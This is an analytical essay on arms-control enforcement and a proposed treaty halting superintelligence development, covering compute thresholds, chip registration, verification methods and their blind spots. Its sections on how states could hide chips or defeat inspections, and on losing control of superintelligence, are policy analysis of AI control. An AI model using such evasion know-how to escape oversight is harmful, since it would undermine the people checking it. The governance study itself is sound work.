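Downs and colleagues define a treaty's depth as the gap between what it requires and what states would have done without it. A deeper treaty makes cheating more rewarding, so it needs a heavier punishment. In their example, two countries start with tariffs of 100%, and each responds to cheating by suspending the deal. A two-period suspension is enough to protect a tariff cut of 5%. The largest cut the countries can sustain, about 37%, requires ending the deal forever after a single violation.

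In the example, each period is worth 5% less than the one before. At that rate, losing a benefit forever is equivalent to losing 19 periods of it now, because 0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³ + … = 19. The threat of ending a treaty cannot deter a state that would gain more than 19 periods' worth of the treaty's benefits from one breach. If inspectors would catch only half of all breaches, that threshold falls to 9.5 periods. A breach that led to a decisive strategic advantage could be worth far more, and the winner might also be able to prevent the punishment.

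Trade law developed much as this theory predicts. Under the old rules, a country could block a ruling against it, and members used sanctions only once. When they agreed to deeper cuts in trade barriers in the 1990s, they created the World Trade Organization and made retaliation automatic unless every member objected. But a great power could still disable one of the strongest enforcement systems that states had created. In 2019 the United States paralyzed the organization's appeals body by blocking new judges, so a losing country could avoid a final ruling by appealing.

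### Three treaties under strain

In August 2013 a sarin attack killed hundreds of people in Ghouta, near Damascus. The United States threatened air strikes, and within weeks Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) carry out the treaty's inspections. Syria declared about 1,300 metric tons of chemical weapons material, which other countries helped remove and destroy.

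Bashar al-Assad's government did not declare everything. Its air force used sarin again at Khan Shaykhun in 2017 and also dropped chlorine, which is hard to control because it has ordinary uses such as purifying water. Outsiders could see these breaches, and investigators identified who was responsible. But Russia ended one inquiry with its UN Security Council veto, and the penalties were too weak to stop Assad. They included two rounds of Western air strikes and, in 2021, the loss of Syria's vote in the OPCW.

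Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. *Global chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (Euronews, 2026) reports that the OPCW restored Syria's vote in July 2026. *Syria moves to destroy chemical weapons remnants, pursue accountability* (Hammoud, 2026), from the Syrian state news agency, describes the new government working with inspectors to destroy weapons that Assad had hidden. *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (Al-Monitor, 2026) reports that the OPCW has confirmed the destruction of at least 42 aerial bombs, the first such destruction since 2014. The treaty did not reliably restrain Assad, but it remained in force after his fall and gave his successors an accepted way to prove they were disarming.

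The 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty worked better at first. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles by 1991, and inspections of each other's sites continued until 2001. American officials say Russia began developing a banned cruise missile in the mid-2000s, after the inspections had ended. The United States publicly accused Russia of the violation in 2014, and Russia denied it. The United States withdrew in 2019, partly because China had never joined and was free to build such missiles.

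Russia then promised not to deploy missiles of this type unless the United States did so first, but it dropped that promise in August 2025. The promise lasted six years, compared with 32 for the treaty, though Russia was probably breaking the treaty for part of that time. The comparison overstates the treaty's advantage, because relations between the two countries were much worse by 2019, when Russia made the promise.

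The third case is the 1997 treaty banning antipersonnel landmines. More than 160 countries joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, five members that border Russia decided they might need mines to defend themselves. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026.

Leaving was legal and brought criticism but no serious penalty. For these countries, the ban was legally binding but worked much like a self-imposed limit. They did have to give six months' notice, whereas a government can drop a pledge overnight. If a country is at war, its withdrawal cannot take effect until the fighting ends. Ukraine instead declared that it was suspending the treaty, although the text has no procedure for suspension.

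| Treaty | Did states keep it when tempted? | Did new leaders keep it? | Could others see a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons ban in Syria | No | Assad broke it; his successors are cooperating | Yes |
| INF Treaty | At first, but Russia probably broke it later | It survived the Soviet collapse, but not Putin and Trump | Yes until 2001, less clearly afterward |
| Landmine ban | Most members did, but five withdrew | Mostly | Withdrawals yes, secret stocks less so |

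Temptation weakened these treaties much as it weakens promises. They did better on the other two tests, because new governments inherited them and outsiders had some way to check compliance.

### What would a limit on superhuman AI look like?

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) draft a treaty that shows how much such a limit would involve. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence because it expects current methods to lead to human extinction. They want a halt that could last for decades, but accept that governments do not yet have the political will for one.

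The draft limits the amount of computation that developers may use to train an AI model, measured in arithmetic operations.

| Operations used in a training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | American and Chinese inspectors at the site must approve it in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited, unless the treaty's technical body grants an exception |

These limits are low. In mid-2025, between 50 and 100 existing models had already used more than 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using those models, but could use at most 10²³ operations to retrain them. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what a model can do, but nobody can reliably predict that before training it.

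To enforce the thresholds, governments would need to know where the chips are. Within 120 days, each would have to register every cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025. These clusters would have to be in declared facilities that inspectors could visit, and the treaty's technical body would track newly made chips. At full speed, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10²² operations and about two years to perform 10²⁴.

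The draft also bans some research, since better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less computation. The ban covers research on more efficient training methods, training across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Researchers could still work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Each country would penalize banned research at home, and the United States and China could interview scientists or place auditors in high-risk organizations.

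The two countries would form an Executive Council, which could add members later and would act only by consensus. If the council found a violation, it could require more monitoring, make a country give up hardware, or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence of a project to build superintelligence could sabotage it or destroy its hardware by force. The other members would agree in advance not to treat a proportionate attack as aggression.

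Leaving the agreement would be much harder than leaving the landmine ban. A country would have to give 12 months' notice and meanwhile hand over or disable its large chip clusters. Even after leaving, it would face attack if it tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues suggest that members could go further by installing switches that let each side shut down the other's chips, or by keeping key hardware in third countries.

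If the agreement worked, it would prevent anyone from losing control of a superintelligence or using one to gain a decisive strategic advantage. It would do much less about existing AI, so a government could keep using its current models to plan strikes or watch its citizens.

### What could inspectors detect?

No treaty can rely on a single verification method. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) examines many methods and assumes that a well-resourced government is trying to defeat them.

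| Method | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Visits, chip counts and cameras | That declared chips stay where they should be | Chips that nobody declared |
| Chips that report their location | Roughly where a chip is, without a visit | Chips whose secret key someone has stolen, and older chips without the feature |
| Re-running part of a declared job | Whether the records of a chip's work are accurate | Work on undeclared chips; both sides must also trust the computers that repeat the job |
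| Limits on data flowing between groups of chips | That the groups are not working together on a large training run | What people use a finished model for |
| A secure processor beside each chip | Whether the chip's memory matches its declared work | Tampering, if the protection fails |
| Tests of a finished model | Some of what that model can do | Abilities that the tests fail to bring out |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Almost any violation that people know about | Secrets that insiders keep |

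Visits could begin immediately if governments allowed them. Data-flow limits also look practical, because text passing between a model and its users uses much less bandwidth than the data chips exchange during training. For example, inspectors could allow fast connections within a group of 128 chips but only slow ones to the outside. Most of the other methods are not ready. Scher and Thiergart think a version of the secure processor could be designed and tested in under two years and then added to existing chips.

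These methods are much better at showing that nobody is building a new system than at showing how a government uses one it already has. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, notes that training a leading model may require 10,000 or 100,000 specialized chips, but running it takes only a few. The weights of the top openly available models take up about a terabyte and fit on an ordinary portable drive. Developers also make many copies during training, and no one has found a way to prove to a rival that every copy is gone.

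To verify a limit on use, inspectors would first have to find every copy of the model. Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping the weights inside secure, closely monitored data centers. Inspectors would then need to tell banned work from permitted work, which for military systems could mean seeing a rival's war plans. Software might check the work without showing it to people, but nobody has built a version that rival governments would both trust with such secrets.

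### Secret projects and better algorithms

A state determined to cheat could hide chips before the treaty began. Scher and colleagues expect sites with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents to be easy to spot from their size and power use, and think intelligence agencies could probably find sites as small as 10,000. But a 10,000-chip site running at full speed would reach the banned level of 10²⁴ operations in about 28 hours. To find smaller sites, outsiders would depend heavily on help from the host government, which might itself be cheating.

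This is why the proposals focus on tracking chips rather than searching for buildings. A few factories make nearly all advanced AI chips, so inspectors could track new ones from the start. Chips already scattered are harder to trace, especially if they were smuggled. Barnett adds that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips, and might refuse to open military data centers even if they had nothing to hide.

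Supporters reply that a secret project also needs people. Scher and colleagues estimate that top AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps hundreds are critical. Other governments might notice if many of them disappeared from public life, and the treaty would offer asylum to anyone who exposed a violation. If 500 people knew of a project and each had a 0.5% chance of revealing it in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so that year would be 92%, compared with 22% if only 50 people knew.

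But people can keep secrets longer than that calculation suggests, because they watch each other and fear punishment. The huge Soviet germ weapons program went well over a decade without a senior defector. If AI did most of the research, there would also be fewer people who could reveal the secret.

Better algorithms would weaken the limits on computation over time. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three to 60 each year. Suppose a model takes 16 H100s two years to train today. If the requirement fell threefold each year, then two years from now the same chips could train an equally capable model in under three months. If it fell 60-fold, they could do so in about 12 days after one year.

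The council could lower its thresholds in response, but inspectors would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters, and eventually perhaps home computers. Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers morally undesirable even if it is possible. They say they are not excited about restricting research, but they think the treaty would fail without it. People who are much less worried about extinction would also have to accept a serious restriction on science, enforced with interviews and penalties.

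### Would rivals let each other look?

Inspection can also expose a country's military and commercial secrets. Daley notes that when the United States and the Soviet Union disagreed about the number of test-ban inspections in 1963, each side's figure was a political judgment about how much uncertainty to accept and did not come from a technical expert. Better chips and software can change how much inspectors see, but leaders will still have to decide how much is enough. Domestic opponents can always point to the remaining doubt and demand more.

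The proposals try to protect secrets. Under the draft treaty, inspectors could not take data or storage devices out of a training facility. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections under the START treaties on long-range nuclear weapons despite deep distrust. But those inspectors mostly examined missiles and bombers, whose basic purpose was already known. Inspectors checking AI development would have to examine data centers that might also handle intelligence or ordinary people's private information.

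Challenge inspections of suspicious sites are a weak point in the draft treaty because they require consensus on the Executive Council, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, by contrast, such an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it. Scher and colleagues would let each country keep spying on the other and take protective action if the evidence was strong enough. A veto might therefore look like an admission of guilt, but the other side would have to decide whether to attack without having seen the site.

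### Who would enforce the limit on the enforcers?

The same problem affects punishment. The United States and China could put great pressure on a smaller country that broke the treaty. If one of them broke it, the other would have to act, perhaps against a state with nuclear weapons.

*Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, an online supplement to the pro-ban 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that such a confrontation should be rare. Leaders who understood that superintelligence would kill them and their children would have no reason to cheat. Even a leader who disagreed would probably not defy a coalition of major powers that had made its intentions "crystal clear." If one did, the supplement accepts that military force might be necessary and cites the American attack on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent.

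Neither Iran nor Iraq had nuclear weapons. The United States and Britain bombed Iraq in 1998 after it obstructed weapons inspectors. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, built nuclear weapons and has kept them despite UN sanctions. These cases suggest that states will use force to stop a dangerous program while the target is weak, but they give little reason to expect an attack on the United States or China.

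The reply is more convincing when it appeals to shared fear. If both governments believed that building superintelligence would be suicidal, they would have little temptation to cheat, and the treaty would need little enforcement. The supporters concede that a leader who expected a 95% chance of wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone might still build it. The treaty would therefore need the most enforcement when leaders disagreed about the danger, which is also when they would be less likely to sign it.

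Shared fear also helps support only those limits meant to prevent loss of control. Great powers may all want to keep the option of using obedient AI to coerce weaker neighbors, so they have less reason to create strong limits on how AI is used.

An effective enforcer would create a new danger. The draft treaty would put the United States and China in charge of much of the world's most important computing equipment. Their council could amend the treaty without the other members' consent, so the two countries could loosen the limit together, though neither could do so alone. The treaty would therefore bind everyone else, but its two strongest members would face only a limit they had set for themselves.

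Scher and colleagues accept that governments could misuse centralized chips and the tracking of researchers for authoritarian purposes, and they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and shared control as safeguards. They argue that the current path is worse, because it could leave perhaps one to ten people in control of superintelligence with very little public oversight. This comparison is reasonable if superintelligence is close and someone could control it. If it is decades away, governments would have these surveillance powers long before the danger they were meant to prevent.

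### Could it become too late?

Governments may decide to wait for clearer evidence before giving anyone such powers. Barnett, who also works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argues that by then they may have lost the ability to act. The paper describes 15 ways this could happen and rates how hard each would be to reverse.

| Reversible? | Examples |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms become known; someone trains a dangerous model or releases its weights |
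| Difficult | AI chips spread widely; more countries learn to make them; society comes to depend on AI |
| Yes | AI companies gain political influence; states refuse inspection or are unwilling to punish cheating |

The hardest problems to reverse are technical, though most of the reversible ones are political. A frightening accident could change leaders' minds about inspection within weeks, but researchers would still know the algorithms, and a model that thousands of people had downloaded could not be recalled. Leaders might therefore agree to limits only when it was too late to enforce them.

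The creation of a dangerous model is the most important threshold, because governments would then have to control its use as well as the training of new models. Barnett counts a model as dangerous if it could substantially help to build a catastrophic one, even if it could not cause a catastrophe itself. By that definition, there may be less time than it seems before a dangerous model exists. METR's finding that the pace of progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled suggests that some current models may already be close to meeting it.

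Barnett accepts that nobody knows where the point of no return is. The same uncertainty could support waiting, since the restrictions might turn out to be unnecessary. The paper answers this by recommending measures that keep the option of a halt open without imposing one:

- Governments would find out where advanced chips are and require new ones to report their location.
- They would limit the spread of chip-making equipment and encourage small users to rent computing power instead of buying chips.
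- They would require AI companies to report their models' capabilities and any incidents, and would protect whistleblowers.
- The United States and China would start exchanging information about their largest data centers.

These steps would make a later treaty easier, but some have drawbacks even if no treaty follows. Rules that keep chip-making in a few countries preserve those countries' power over everyone else, and a poorer state may see them as a way to lock in an American or Chinese lead. The steps would also do much less to keep a future limit on use possible, because a government could run a powerful model on hardware too small to attract attention.

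### Pledges that lead to treaties, and pledges that replace them

A limit can bind great powers only if they consent to it, so a treaty between the United States and China would begin with self-restraint on both sides. After that, inspections and penalties could make it harder for either to abandon that restraint. As with monitoring, the two are more likely to agree while neither expects a lasting lead.

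Scher and colleagues use pledges in this way. In their hypothetical first stage, the American and Chinese leaders would renounce certain uses of AI and promise not to be the first to attack critical infrastructure with AI-driven cyberweapons. The two governments would then open secure channels, exchange confidential reports on their most consequential systems, and warn each other before large training runs. They would negotiate and test formal limits only after that. Each stage would give them some of the records and experience needed for the next.

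Voluntary restraint has preceded binding rules before. The nuclear test moratorium of 1958–61 collapsed, but the negotiations that went with it helped prepare the partial test ban of 1963. At the Asilomar conference in 1975, scientists agreed on voluntary guidelines that ruled out some especially dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. The following year, the National Institutes of Health turned much of that approach into rules for the research it funded.

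Governments can also use pledges to put off binding rules. The American proposal for five more years of talks on autonomous weapons could have had that effect. A government that takes part in such talks can claim to be acting responsibly while still building the weapons. With AI, five years could be enough for chips to spread and for developers to train models that nobody can verifiably delete.

A pledge is more likely to lead to a treaty if it has a deadline and creates something a treaty could use, such as a register of chips or a trial inspection. Domestic law can help too. After joining the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States passed a law in 1998 that imposed the convention's rules on Americans. If a president withdrew from the convention, that law would stay in force until Congress repealed it. A similar law on AI could bind companies and officials before any treaty existed.
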